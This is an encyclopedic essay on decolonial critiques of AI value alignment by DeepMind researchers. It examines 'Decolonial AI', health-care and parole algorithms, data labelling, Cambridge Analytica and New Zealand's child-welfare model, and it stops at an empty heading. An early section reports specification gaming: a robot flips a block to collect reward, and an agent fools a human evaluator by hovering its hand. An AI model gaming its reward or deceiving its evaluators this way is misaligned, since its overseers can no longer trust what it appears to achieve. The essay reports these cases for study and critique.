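# Decolonial and sociotechnical critiques of value alignment by DeepMind researchers

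## Value alignment and decolonial thought before 2020

Value alignment is the task of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system act in accordance with human values. Researchers at DeepMind, a London AI company that Google owns, have worked on this task, and some have also asked whose values an aligned system follows and who had the power to choose them. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed (DeepMind), Marie-Therese Png (University of Oxford) and William Isaac (DeepMind) argued that AI can repeat patterns of power that colonial rule set up. In the same year Iason Gabriel, who works on the philosophy of AI at DeepMind, wrote about how to align AI fairly among people who disagree about values. The two papers drew on engineering research on getting machines to do what their designers mean and on scholarship about what colonial rule left behind, two fields that had developed almost entirely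 separately.

### Value alignment and its two parts

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that people who start a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really desire. The Asilomar principles, guidelines for AI research from 2017, call for the goals and behaviour of highly autonomous systems to align with human values. Gabriel (2020) quotes both in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* and divides value alignment into a technical question, how to encode values or principles in a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do, and a normative question, which values or principles, if any, people ought to encode.

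*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the technical part of value alignment with a robot that learned by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it could. Its designers wanted it to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face when it was not touching the block. Flipping the red block over also raises its bottom face and is easier than stacking it, so the robot learned to do that instead.

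CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a primer from a Georgetown University research centre, distinguishes the task the designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer writes down, and what the system actually does. Mohamed and colleagues use only the first and last of these, which they call the ideal specification and the revealed specification. In the Lego case, the designers could try to close the gap between the two by also requiring that the top face of the red block be above its bottom face, and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that a designer can easily miss one such condition, and they expect the problem to grow, because a stronger learning algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would never reach. Having people judge the results does not remove the problem either. In another experiment, an agent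 learned to hover its simulated hand between the camera and an object, and the human evaluator mistook this for a grasp.

The normative part of alignment begins when people disagree about what a system should do, unlike in the Lego task, where nobody disputes what the designers wanted. For example, a system that screens loan applicants can do exactly what the bank intended and still follow a standard that the applicants would reject if asked. This would not count as a failure in technical safety, the research on making AI systems reliably do what their designers or users intend.

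One has to look beyond the machine to see such a fault. Researchers call an approach sociotechnical when it treats a technology together with the people, institutions and power relations around it. *Postcolonial Computing* (Irani, Vertesi and colleagues, 2010) retells the story of a light bulb that European designers made for use in Africa. The designers sealed the parts together so that users could not damage them. The bulb would have passed a laboratory test, but users needed the light in rooms far from any power source and could not adapt the sealed unit.

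### Colonialism, coloniality and decolonisation

Decolonial thought starts with historical colonialism, in which colonial powers seized territory, exploited land and labour, and directly controlled how societies ran. Coloniality refers to the patterns of power that persist after colonial rule ends. For example, an independent country can still run its schools, trade and policing in ways that a colonial administration established.

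The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano gave the idea of coloniality its best-known form, the "coloniality of power". In *Questioning "Race"* he argues that colonial domination produced race, which then organised the world's labour and trade around Europe, and he judges this order more lasting than the colonialism that produced it. Mohamed and colleagues take from Quijano four areas in which coloniality works: authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge together with people's sense of themselves. The last matters most for AI because a system that learns from data also inherits someone's decisions about what counts as knowledge.

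Decolonial writers often describe these relations with the terms metropole and periphery. The metropole is a centre that holds power and sets standards, and the periphery is the places or groups subject to those standards, which may also contest them. Dependency theory, a school of political economy, uses these terms to link the present poverty of some countries to their colonial past. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that one could also describe technology corporations as metropoles, with consumers and civil society at the periphery. They warn that using the terms carelessly reduces real lives to "West and the rest".

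Decolonisation can be territorial, which means ending colonial rule, or structural, which means trying to undo what that rule left in language, culture, economy and thought. Computing is concerned with the structural kind, and *Decolonial AI* distinguishes three views of how to go about it. On the decentring view, people should stop imitating the West and rebuild knowledge around their own histories and problems, as when the Kenyan writer Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o refused to accept English as the unassailable language of teaching. The additive-inclusive view keeps existing knowledge but gives real weight to other traditions alongside it, as historians do when they write Asian and African contributions back into the history of science. On the engagement view, people should constantly examine where any settled knowledge came from, whose interests it supports and whom it silences. Computer scientists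 who study whether an algorithm treats groups fairly already do some of this.

These views conflict. For example, someone who wants English removed from university teaching will not be satisfied by an added course in Swahili literature. The 2020 paper links the additive-inclusive view to pluriversalism, the position that many ways of knowing and living should coexist without one universal standard.

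Mohamed (2018) had already set out the paper's three views in a blog essay, taking them from *As by Fire*, J. Jansen's 2017 book on the South African university. The engagement view became more demanding between the essay and the paper. In the 2018 version, researchers should question their own assumptions. In the 2020 version, they should also put the needs of marginalised people at the centre of design and research.

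### The critique reaches computing

Computing researchers drew on colonial history well before anyone at DeepMind did. Irani and colleagues worked in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design for them, and wrote for others in the field who designed technology for poor countries. In proposing "postcolonial computing", they argued that all design, in Sweden as much as in India, comes from a particular place and carries that place's power with it. They were not offering a method for designing better products for other cultures.

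In one of their cases, a health charity wanted to sell household water filters to poor Indians to protect them from water-borne disease, and it hired an Indian design firm to try out prototypes in homes. The designers drove hundreds of kilometres from village to village looking for people who drank from a dirty river and often fell ill. They found few. Many villagers were content with their water or even proud of it, and those who did complain of bad health mostly blamed excess fluoride in the wells, which the filter did not remove. The charity kept to its plan, and the designers loosened their criteria until they had enough participants. Irani and colleagues attribute the choice to the technology already available. Companies had developed cheap bacterial filters for richer markets, whereas a fluoride filter would have needed new research. Meanwhile, local activists were pressing for a public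 solution to the fluoride problem.

The water filter story comes from the early stage of one ethnographic project. To generalise from it to development aid as a whole, Irani and colleagues rely on the anthropologist James Ferguson's work on Lesotho, where World Bank reports recommended agricultural technology to farmers who had lost their arable land to Dutch settlers. The water case itself establishes a narrower point that is quite useful for alignment, namely that the filter could have met its specification perfectly even though the people who would use it had no say in which problem the specification addressed.

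Irani and colleagues describe how one of them had interned for a multinational that planned to sell home sensors for the elderly in Brazil, Russia, India and China. The company was short of travel money, so it sent the intern to immigrant families in a mid-sized American town to learn about each national culture's attitudes to ageing. The families called themselves American in some settings and foreign in others, and their habits fitted neither label. Irani and colleagues concluded that people continually produce culture together, and that a table of national traits misdescribes it. If they are right, an engineer cannot look up the values of India and load them into a machine, and neither more respect nor a more detailed table would solve the problem.

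*Ubicomp's Colonial Impulse* (Dourish and Mainwaring, 2012) extended the critique from projects in poor countries to computing's general ambitions. It criticised ubiquitous computing, the programme of building computers into everyday surroundings. It placed the programme's aim of covering everything in a colonial intellectual tradition and discussed ways to decolonise its research methods. Paul Dourish had earlier co-written *Postcolonial Computing*. Scott Mainwaring worked at Intel Labs, so a corporate researcher had co-written criticism of this kind eight years before *Decolonial AI*.

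Syed Mustafa Ali of the Open University applied the word "decolonial" to computing as a whole. In *A Brief Introduction to Decolonial Computing* (2016), he asked whether computing needs decolonising and how one would do it, and he described the proposal as coming from the fringes of the discipline. Elsewhere he writes that he is undecided about decentring as such. He objects to Eurocentrism, and he can imagine a pluriversal world with several centres.

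In *Data colonialism* (2018), the sociologist Nick Couldry and his co-author Ulises Mejias reject the saying that data are the new oil because data, unlike oil, do not occur in nature. Companies first have to arrange daily life so that it yields a stream of data, which they then appropriate. Couldry and Mejias see this as a new form of colonialism that combines the extractive habits of the old empires with the quantifying methods of computing. Paola Ricaurte's 2019 work focuses more on knowledge. According to Mohamed and colleagues, she treats the belief that data are the way to know the world as itself an expression of the coloniality of power, because it denies that other ways of knowing exist.

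Data colonialism in this sense operates wherever people or things connect to digital infrastructure, in London as in Lagos. This makes the theory widely applicable but strains the comparison with historical colonialism, because colonised peoples lost their land and often their lives, while a social network user in London has lost neither. A theory that applies one word to both needs a further account of who is worse off and why. Quijano's concept of coloniality, which stresses race and the global division of labour, provides one. This may be why *Decolonial AI* draws on both theories.

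### Mohamed's essay of 2018

Mohamed came to these questions as an engineer. He grew up in Lenasia, a township south of Johannesburg, and began studying engineering at the University of the Witwatersrand in 2002. He later moved into machine learning research and joined DeepMind. With Benjamin Rosman and others, he founded the Deep Learning Indaba, a non-profit that works to strengthen machine learning and AI in Africa. Wits University's *Wits and the making of an AI global leader* (2026) reports that the Indaba has members from 49 African countries and reaches its tenth anniversary in 2027, which implies that it was founded in 2017. In October 2017, DeepMind launched its own research unit for these questions, DeepMind Ethics & Society.

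A press article, *The problems AI has today go back* (2020), traces Mohamed's essay to the Rhodes Must Fall protests of 2015, in which students at the University of Cape Town demanded the removal of a statue of the British colonialist Cecil Rhodes. The article describes the essay as a call to decolonise artificial intelligence. The essay itself does not mention the protests, and it predicts such a call more than it makes one.

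Mohamed claims that AI only appears to be global. The work is concentrated in a few places and groups of people, and its practitioners rely on unquestioned inherited values and assume that everyone needs and welcomes what they build. He expects that someone will eventually demand that the field decolonise. He is unsure whether decolonisation is the critical thinking that a responsible field needs or is irrelevant to the problems of designing AI for people.

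Mohamed considers engagement the most relevant of the three views to AI practice. But researchers on fairness, transparency, safety and governance were already asking the same questions under other names and close to the technical detail, so he questions what the word "decolonisation" would add. He also discusses a warning by Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang, who wrote in 2012 that decolonisation means the return of indigenous land and life and is not a metaphor for other improvements to society. Mohamed agrees that the term loses its meaning when used loosely. He prefers plainer language, and worries still more that talk of decolonisation can replace, and so delay, the deep social, institutional and personal change he calls transformation.

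Mohamed returns to the idea because of a forecast by the technology investor Kai-Fu Lee, who wrote in the *New York Times* in 2017 that most countries would have to negotiate with whichever country supplied their AI software, China or the United States, and would in effect become its economic dependants. Mohamed immediately sees a resemblance to colonialism and reasons that the remedies people tried after colonialism may be worth borrowing. He takes their basis to be self-ownership and its protection. For AI, he takes this to mean open-source software, open data, open-access publication and machine learning tools that anyone can use, along with more work on fairness, privacy, safety and governance and a habit of challenging settled assumptions.

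The translation is the weakest step in the essay. Open tools let a programmer in Nairobi build things without asking permission, but they do not give her the computing power to compete with the countries in Lee's forecast. Open data is also available to the largest companies, which are best placed to profit from it. Mohamed offers no argument that openness amounts to ownership, and Couldry and Mejias's article, published a few months earlier, would have given him reason to doubt it.

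The essay also lacks two ideas that became central to *Decolonial AI*. It lists "metropole-vs-south" among the too-easy oppositions that researchers should move beyond, whereas *Decolonial AI* uses metropole and periphery as a tool of analysis, with a caution. The essay also counts safety among the protections that the field already has, without addressing whose values a safe system would serve.

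## The 2020 paper's case that AI repeats colonial patterns of power

*Decolonial AI* takes up the question that Mohamed's essay left out. Mohamed, Png and Isaac declared equal contributions and submitted the paper to *Philosophy & Technology* on 16 January 2020. The journal accepted it on 26 May and put it online on 12 July. They stated that the opinions were their own and did not necessarily reflect their organisations' policies, so the paper cannot be taken as DeepMind's position. They discussed it with colleagues and thank Gabriel, among others, as well as Vafa Ghazavi, who later wrote with Gabriel about aligning AI with a whole society.

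### From values in science to algorithmic coloniality

The argument starts with the role of values in science. Philosophers distinguish epistemic values, such as consistency and falsifiability, from contextual values, which are moral, social or personal concerns. Mohamed and colleagues report a strong consensus that contextual values can legitimately influence which projects scientists pursue and how they apply the results. If so, the builders of an AI system cannot defend it by saying they merely followed the data, because someone chose the problem and defined success.

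Reformers in research ethics tried to write such values into rules. After scandals like the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials watched syphilis progress in Black men and withheld treatment, they settled on three principles: respect for persons, beneficence, and a just distribution of the risks of research. Mohamed and colleagues accept that these were a milestone but think they miss new kinds of harm and the experience of under-represented groups. They argue that the 2017 Asilomar principles have a similar gap, because they concentrated on autonomous weapons and the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) and did not address whose values AI represents or why its benefits and risks fall so unequally. They also fault the Asilomar principles for not distinguishing "social safety" from technical safety. They never define social safety, but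 the context suggests it means protection from harms that depend on how people use a system and on whom.

"Decolonial AI" proposes using colonial history to anticipate the harms of AI systems before they are in use. It compares digital spaces to territories, which can become places of extraction as land did. It also argues that institutions, habits of thought and ways of developing technology persist from the colonial past without anyone questioning them. It calls the result "algorithmic coloniality", which extends Couldry and Mejias's idea of data colonialism from the taking of data to what algorithms do across societies when they allocate resources, influence behaviour and act on existing discrimination.

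The paper describes three categories of algorithmic coloniality. In algorithmic oppression, automated systems extend the unjust power of one social group over another. In algorithmic exploitation, the companies and institutions around algorithms take unfair advantage of people who are often already marginalised. In algorithmic dispossession, regulatory policies concentrate power, assets or rights in a minority and deprive the majority of them.

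Mohamed and colleagues group five "sites of coloniality" under these categories: decision systems under oppression, ghost work and beta-testing under exploitation, and national AI policy and international development under dispossession. They define a site as a case of structural inequality that can be placed in historical context as a continuation of colonialism. This definition is easy to meet, because almost any inequality in a formerly colonised country has some colonial context. Including a case on the list therefore proves little, and each case needs its own evidence.

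### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

The paper's best evidence is a case described before the five sites. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined a commercial algorithm that helped American health systems choose patients for "high-risk care management", which offers dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this class to roughly 200 million people a year. The researchers had rare access to the algorithm's inputs, target and scores, along with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

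The algorithm did not use race. From one year's insurance claims it predicted what a patient's care would cost in the next year, and the health systems treated this as a measure of how much care the patient needed. Let R be the score, C the cost and H the number of active chronic illnesses, and let E stand for the average. For cost, a given score meant roughly the same thing in both groups:

E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, White]

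At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. For illness, the same score meant different things:

E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, White]

At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients had to be sicker to reach the same score because they generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Predicting costs more accurately would not have helped, since the predictions would still have reproduced the inequality in spending.

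Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Mohamed and colleagues summarise the harm as a higher rate of rejection for African-American patients, but this holds only when comparing patients of equal need. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 19.2% of those who enrolled, so someone comparing only enrolment rates would have found nothing wrong, or even concluded that the programme favoured Black patients.

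The researchers also trained new algorithms, again without using race. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Using a target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

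Finding and reducing this fault did not require decolonial theory. History is relevant to why costs differed even though every patient in the sample had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues mention transport, jobs and childcare, discrimination by doctors, and mistrust of the health system, which some research traces to the Tuskegee syphilis study. Choosing a better target for the algorithm corrects the score but leaves these causes in place. Mohamed and colleagues also look at the buyers of such tools, large health systems that prioritized value for money over addressing inequity. The problem began with that choice, which a statistical audit does not examine.

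### Automated decisions and the records behind them

Mohamed and colleagues list one site under oppression, algorithmic decision systems. Their examples include facial recognition on Singapore's lamp posts, predictive policing in New Delhi, national identity systems in India and Kenya, and a child-welfare model in New Zealand. In the United States, they point to tools that learn from records of discriminatory policing and to many everyday failures, including classifiers that mark Black and queer speech as toxic. They propose understanding such harms as "continuous to, and inextricably linked with" histories of racist expropriation.

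A dispute about American courts shows what such a history can add to an ordinary fairness analysis, which compares a system's predictions or errors across groups. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) describes the argument over COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica accused its maker, Northpointe, of racial discrimination because the score violated equalised odds. This requires that people with the same true outcome, for example those who do not reoffend, receive a given prediction at the same rate whatever their race. Northpointe replied that the score was calibrated, meaning that people with the same prediction reoffended at the same rate whatever their race. Other researchers then proved that no score can meet both standards except in special cases, such as perfect prediction or an outcome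 that does not depend on race.

Loftus and colleagues point out that neither standard forbids a system from preserving a bias already in the outcome. If police are unfairly quicker to decide that minority parolees have broken their conditions, a model that predicts those decisions perfectly will pass on the unfairness and still satisfy both standards. An analyst who knows the police force's history has a reason to distrust its records that comparing error rates would not give her.

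Mohamed and colleagues also hope to free the analysis from North American and European definitions of identity and harm. This seems right, since an audit using American racial categories would reveal little about a system in New Delhi. But their own treatment of the Asian and African cases is thin. They do little more than name the systems and cite work that raises human rights concerns. To show colonial continuity in Delhi's policing system, they would need to trace a specific link, such as one between police registers under British rule and the categories in the present database. Independent governments run these systems on their own citizens, and a government can have reasons for surveillance that have nothing to do with a former empire.

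### Ghost work

AI systems learn from examples that people have labelled. Mohamed and colleagues follow the researchers Gray and Suri in calling people who label data for a living "ghost workers". These labellers work remotely through online platforms or in dedicated companies, and in extreme cases they are prisoners or people in severe economic need, in places with limited labour laws. Mohamed and colleagues call the situation complicated. The work can bring economic development, flexible hours and new forms of rehabilitation, but they also describe very low pay and little concern for working conditions or support.

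To link today's labour practices to colonialism, Mohamed and colleagues cite research on how colonial history affects the regulation and enforcement of labour standards, and research that connects past colonial activity to present economic inequality. Companies can move work across borders to wherever that inequality makes labour cheap. As partial evidence that the data industry does this, Mohamed and colleagues note that many ghost workers live in formerly colonised places.

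The workers' location is weak evidence of a colonial pattern by itself, because a company that looked only for low wages, good internet connections and English speakers would end up in many of the same places. Even so, their case shows an advantage of the decolonial approach over a fairness audit. An audit examines how a finished system treats the people it makes decisions about, so a hiring tool that treated every applicant equally could pass even if its makers had underpaid everyone who labelled its training data. A historical account of the industry includes those workers.

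Mohamed and colleagues cite evidence on data labelling from 2018 and 2019, before chatbots built on large language models became widely used. It cannot establish what data workers' pay and conditions are in 2025 and 2026.

### Cambridge Analytica and the places where companies test

Beta-testing means trying an early version of software on real users to find its faults. Mohamed and colleagues connect it to the use of British colonies as laboratories for medicine and science, and to experiments on African Americans, from those on enslaved women in the nineteenth century to the Tuskegee study. They use the term "ethics dumping" for the export of harmful or unethical practices to vulnerable populations or poorer countries. A company commits "ethics shirking" when it does only what the law requires in response to harm.

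The leading example in "Decolonial AI" is Cambridge Analytica, the British political consultancy notorious for its use of Facebook data. The paper claims that the company developed and tested tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, intending to use them later in the United States and Britain. According to the paper, the company chose the two countries partly for their weaker data protection laws, and its systems interfered in the elections, for which the paper cites Nyabola (2018), and worked against social cohesion. The paper also asks why the company's conduct drew international attention only once it affected Western democracies.

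In October 2020, three months after the paper appeared, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), published the final account of an investigation it had opened in 2017. It had examined 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents from Cambridge Analytica, its parent company SCL and others involved. It found that the company mostly used well-known methods and free software libraries. The models had some success in predicting the traits of people whose data was used to build them, but were likely much less accurate for anyone else. Staff privately doubted their managers' public claims, and the advertised 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults appeared to be an exaggeration.

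The dates also cast doubt on the claim that Africa came first. SCL commissioned a campaign tool called Ripon in early 2014 for that year's American midterm elections, and in June it signed the contract for the Facebook data on American voters. Both came before the Nigerian election. The Kenyan election took place after the 2016 American presidential race, so it cannot have been a rehearsal for that race. In Britain, the ICO found evidence of an intention to target voters in 2014, but this work does not appear to have gone ahead. The company took no part in the 2016 referendum on EU membership beyond some early enquiries.

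The ICO's letter does not mention Kenya or Nigeria, so it does not clear the company of what it did there. The ICO had concentrated on political uses of the Facebook data. A former member of the parliamentary sub-committee that had asked for the findings complained in Byline Times (2020) that the letter was limited in scope and neglected issues such as reports that the Trump campaign had tried to deter African-American voters. The company may still have tried other tools in Africa first. A campaign can also inflame divisions with crude advertisements, without accurate predictions.

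The charge of ethics dumping depends on why a company chooses a place, and evidence from the ICO gives it some support. Near its end, the company drew up plans to move its data offshore to avoid the ICO's scrutiny, but it stopped trading before it could carry them out. These plans make it more plausible that weak data protection attracted the company to Kenya and Nigeria, but they do not prove it. The least supported part of the story is that a powerful technology was perfected on Africans and then used against the West.

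### The New Zealand model that officials wanted to test

Mohamed and colleagues describe New Zealand's child-welfare model as another case of beta-testing, in which the government deployed predictive algorithms that "initially targeted Māori", the country's indigenous people. The documentary record does not support the claim that the government deployed the algorithms or the claim that they initially targeted Māori.

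*Final report on feasibility of using predictive risk modelling* recounts that the government proposed, in a 2012 White Paper, to use predictive models to help professionals identify children at risk of abuse or neglect, subject to a feasibility study and trials. The ministry commissioned a model from the economist Rhema Vaithianathan. According to *Vulnerable children*, a summary on a government research site, the model drew on data from several sources and scored each child whenever the family started receiving a main welfare benefit. The score estimated the probability that officials would substantiate abuse or neglect by the time the child was five. Whether a child got a score depended on the family receiving a benefit, not on ethnicity.

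In November 2014, officials sent Anne Tolley, the new Minister for Social Development, a briefing on how to test the model, according to ANZSOG's *Governing by Algorithm* (2022), a teaching case for public servants. RNZ's *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'* (2015) reports that they wanted to score all 60,000 babies born in one year and check over the next two years how accurate the predictions were. McLean's *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study* reports that a public health statistician at the University of Otago condemned the plan in a scientific review, which went to the ethics committee with the ministry's application. When the plan became public in July 2015, Tolley said that these were children, not "lab rats", and that the study would not go ahead.

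So the government never carried out the study of newborns. *MSD trials Predictive Risk Modelling*, from the New Zealand Family Violence Clearinghouse, also describes a separate trial in which the ministry applied modelling to reported concerns about children. The stated aim was to support professional judgement, not replace it. A trial of this kind still falls short of the deployment that Mohamed and colleagues describe.

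A more careful version of their objection would still hold given these facts. The model learned from officials' past findings of maltreatment. If officials had investigated Māori families more readily than others, the model would have reproduced that disparity, as with the parole records. If Māori families also claimed benefits more often, more of their children would have received a score. The proposed study would also have fitted the history of experimentation that the paper invokes. According to press reports, officials would have rated newborns as high-risk and then not intervened. The Tuskegee study is infamous because researchers observed men with syphilis without treating them.

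The later history of the research further complicates the colonial pattern. Crampton (2023), an economist at a New Zealand think tank, claims that New Zealand researchers took the work to an American county after the minister's decision. His article is an opinion piece by someone who regrets that decision. If he is right about where the work went, an American county accepted an experiment that a former British colony had refused, which is the reverse of ethics dumping.

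The third example of beta-testing took place entirely in the United States, where the data analytics company Palantir and the New Orleans police department tried out predictive policing without public approval. The police used the tools to select individuals and neighbourhoods for surveillance, which fell disproportionately on African Americans. Because the testers and the people they tested on were in the same country, this case counts as colonial only under the broad idea of coloniality, in which racial hierarchy outlives the empires that created it.

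### Rules and development projects made elsewhere

Dispossession concerns who writes the rules. In discussing national AI policy, Mohamed and colleagues cite a survey of ethics guidelines that found Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia under-represented. They also cite the 2019 G20 summit, where India, Indonesia and South Africa were among the countries that refused to sign the Osaka Track, a declaration on international data flows, because they did not see their interests represented in it. Mohamed and colleagues have similar worries about the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Once many governments have adopted a standard, latecomers must adapt to it even if it doesn't suit their needs or budgets.

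Mohamed and colleagues analyze this in terms of metropole and periphery, and warn that a metropole's norms may close off alternatives that others would have preferred. A test of error rates does not address who sets the norms, because it presupposes a standard of fairness and someone with the authority to choose it. The paper comes closest to the normative part of value alignment when it raises this question.

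The G20 example only partly supports the claim. It shows that some governments considered the declaration unrepresentative, but also that they could refuse to sign, which a colony could not have done. To establish dispossession, Mohamed and colleagues would need to examine the consequences of refusal, such as whether these countries lost trade or investment or ended up following the rules anyway, and they do not. Elsewhere in the same passage, they say more cautiously that one can argue that dependence undermines the agency of developing countries.

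Mohamed and colleagues' last site is international development, where governments, charities and companies promote AI as a solution to poverty and other social problems under labels such as "AI for Good". They trace failures of development projects to paternalism, faith in technical solutions, and "predatory inclusion", which brings people into a system on terms that harm them. The paper links these projects to colonial and postcolonial governments, which also treated development schemes as experiments, often with former colonisers in charge. Mohamed and colleagues want affected communities to help develop the systems.

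Like the discussion of national policy, this one includes no AI system whose results the reader could examine. It relies on older criticism of information technology for poor countries, including work by Irani and colleagues on a water filter that addressed a problem many of the villagers did not have. A fairness audit of such a project could check whether the product worked equally well for everyone who received it, but would not examine who had decided that they needed it.

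### When continuity is a cause and when it is a likeness

Mohamed and colleagues write of digital "analogues" of colonial territory, but they also describe the harms of decision systems as continuous with colonial history. An analogy requires only that past and present arrangements share a structure, such as a powerful centre that tests its inventions on people with little protection. A causal claim requires more, because it implies that the present arrangement would be different if the colonial past had been different.

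Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, explain how to make claims of this kind precise. A researcher draws a diagram with a point for every factor and an arrow for every influence, then asks what would change if one factor had been different. Several diagrams can fit the same data, so choosing between them also requires experiments and expert knowledge, including qualitative knowledge from the social sciences. Kusner and Loftus warn that experiments can underestimate discrimination, because an experimenter can change the name on a patient's file but not everything that race has meant in the patient's life. Historical evidence can therefore be part of the analysis, as long as the historian says which arrows it supports.

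The health-care case comes closest to meeting this standard. Barriers and mistrust reduce the care patients receive, which lowers spending and therefore their scores. Obermeyer and colleagues measured the later steps directly. For the earlier ones, they cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors and found that those with Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care. The earliest step, from slavery and colonial rule to the way American medicine treats Black patients, is supported by historical scholarship. It is plausible, but nobody in this literature has estimated how much of the $1,801 gap it explains.

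On ghost work, research connects colonial activity to present inequality, and companies send labelling to places where it is cheap. But the argument lacks a comparison between former colonies and other countries with similar wages, languages and internet access. If companies treat the two groups alike, then colonial history matters to the industry only to the extent that it made some countries poor. It would still be a cause, possibly a major one, but it would play the same role for call centres and clothing factories.

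On the evidence Mohamed and colleagues give, Cambridge Analytica's work in Africa is only analogous to colonialism. The company was British and operated in two former British colonies, and old ties may have helped it find clients there, but Mohamed and colleagues trace no such connection. Whether a practice grew out of colonialism or only resembles it affects the remedy. If labour rules that date from colonial rule keep annotators' pay low, a government that wants to raise it should start with those rules. A strong data protection law would benefit Kenyan voters whatever the origin of the company's behaviour.

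Since Mohamed and colleagues present their method as foresight, they can reasonably use analogies without proving that they are causal. Someone who remembers colonial medicine will ask who bears the risk of a trial at the right time, before the trial starts. But a familiar pattern also makes it easy to assume facts that are not true. In the New Zealand case, the 2020 paper described a proposed study that a minister had stopped in 2015 as a deployment against Māori.

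## What the 2020 paper asked of AI researchers, and its critics

After describing algorithmic coloniality, Mohamed and colleagues proposed three tactics that AI researchers could use to address it: a critical technical practice, in which engineers question their own assumptions as they work; reverse tutelage, in which people on the periphery teach those at the centre; and renewed political communities, which would give people some power over the technology that others use on them.

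### A critical technical practice

The phrase "critical technical practice" comes from the computer scientist Philip Agre, who wrote in 1997 about the lessons of trying to reform AI. Mohamed and colleagues describe his proposal as a middle ground between developing new algorithms and criticising the assumptions behind them. The proposal became influential in human–computer interaction and design. *Decolonial AI* adds colonial history to the things an engineer should examine.

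The main change Mohamed and colleagues want is for developers to move beyond impact assessments done as a secondary task and keep raising political questions during the technical work. For example, before training the American health-care algorithm, the team behind it could have asked whether past spending was a fair measure of need among patients on whom hospitals had spent less. Someone on the team has to know the history and have enough authority to hold up the work, but asking the question takes no new mathematics.

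Mohamed and colleagues apply the practice to five topics: fairness, safety, diversity, policy and resistance. On fairness, they favour newer measures that account for more context through causal reasoning or interaction with people, because the right definition of fairness often depends on politics. They want diversity to change how a team thinks, so that the team directly confronts questions of power and cultural colonialism. They reject the usual arguments that diverse teams work better or that hiring them is a moral duty.

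Their most concrete example concerns resistance, by which they mean using AI itself against colonial patterns. To find and reduce systematic bias in medical care, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared deaths and psychiatric readmissions within 30 days by race, gender and type of insurance, a proxy for socioeconomic status. The study used AI to examine how hospitals treat patients, unlike the health-care algorithm, which had helped hospitals decide whom to treat.

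### Reverse tutelage

Historians of empire have shown that revolt, activism and organisation by colonised people changed how people in the colonising countries saw colonialism. Mohamed and colleagues call this reverse tutelage and want AI researchers to seek it out.

Mohamed and colleagues reason that every dataset reflects someone's selection and interpretation. An engineer who instead believes that enough data will give a complete picture of the world has little reason to consult the people in the data. But if datasets are selective, deciding what to include is a form of power, and the people left out know things that the engineer does not. They propose three ways for engineers to learn from these people: dialogue, documentation and design.

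Dialogue means exchange between cultures in which neither side's ethics counts as universal from the start. The 2020 paper's example is Payal Arora's work, which questions the evidence behind privacy research and calls for "epistemic disobedience", a refusal to let the established centres decide what counts as knowledge. For design, the paper suggests involving communities in developing ways to hold algorithms accountable. To learn how people understand AI, it also mentions citizens' juries, in which a small group of the public hears evidence and deliberates.

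The documentation example is the clearest of the three. A model card is a short document that developers publish with a trained model to explain what it is for, how well it performs and where it fails. The 2019 paper that introduced model cards included one for a toxicity scorer, a program that estimates how abusive a comment is. If such a program learns from comments in which a word like "gay" appears mostly in insults, it may rate a harmless sentence containing the word as toxic. According to Mohamed and colleagues, affected users exposed the scorer's limitations, which led to documented improvements in later releases.

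This case shows that reverse tutelage can produce a result that outsiders can check, but also that it requires little of a company. Users taught the developers after the release, when the faults had already affected them, and the developers decided whether to act on what they were taught. A card records a fault without giving anyone the right to have it fixed. Mohamed and colleagues concede that a critical viewpoint may not have driven such measures and that the measures have limitations.

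### Renewed political communities

Mohamed and colleagues argue that the decision systems they criticise lacked meaningful engagement with the people targeted. They blame paternalism and ask developers to replace benevolence with solidarity. For instance, a benevolent company might decide what would help a group of farmers and give it to them, whereas under solidarity the farmers could change or refuse the plan. Such communities would also share in the ownership of advanced technologies and have ways to contest, redress and reverse what a system does.

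One practice Mohamed and colleagues suggest is contrapuntal analysis, which the literary critic Edward Said developed for reading an empire's culture together with the experience of the people it ruled. They want to use it to expose oppositions, such as the West and the rest or the scientist and the humanist, that AI researchers build into their products without noticing. They also draw on anticolonial writing about friendship between people on different sides of an empire, and hope for similar alliances between developers and users.

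The more practical advice is to support grassroots organisations such as Data for Black Lives, Black in AI, Queer in AI and the Deep Learning Indaba, which Mohamed had co-founded. These organisations can change who becomes an AI researcher and what they work on. Mohamed and colleagues also want people such as patients and voters to be able to reverse automated decisions, which supporting these organisations does not by itself make possible.

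### The paragraph on AI safety

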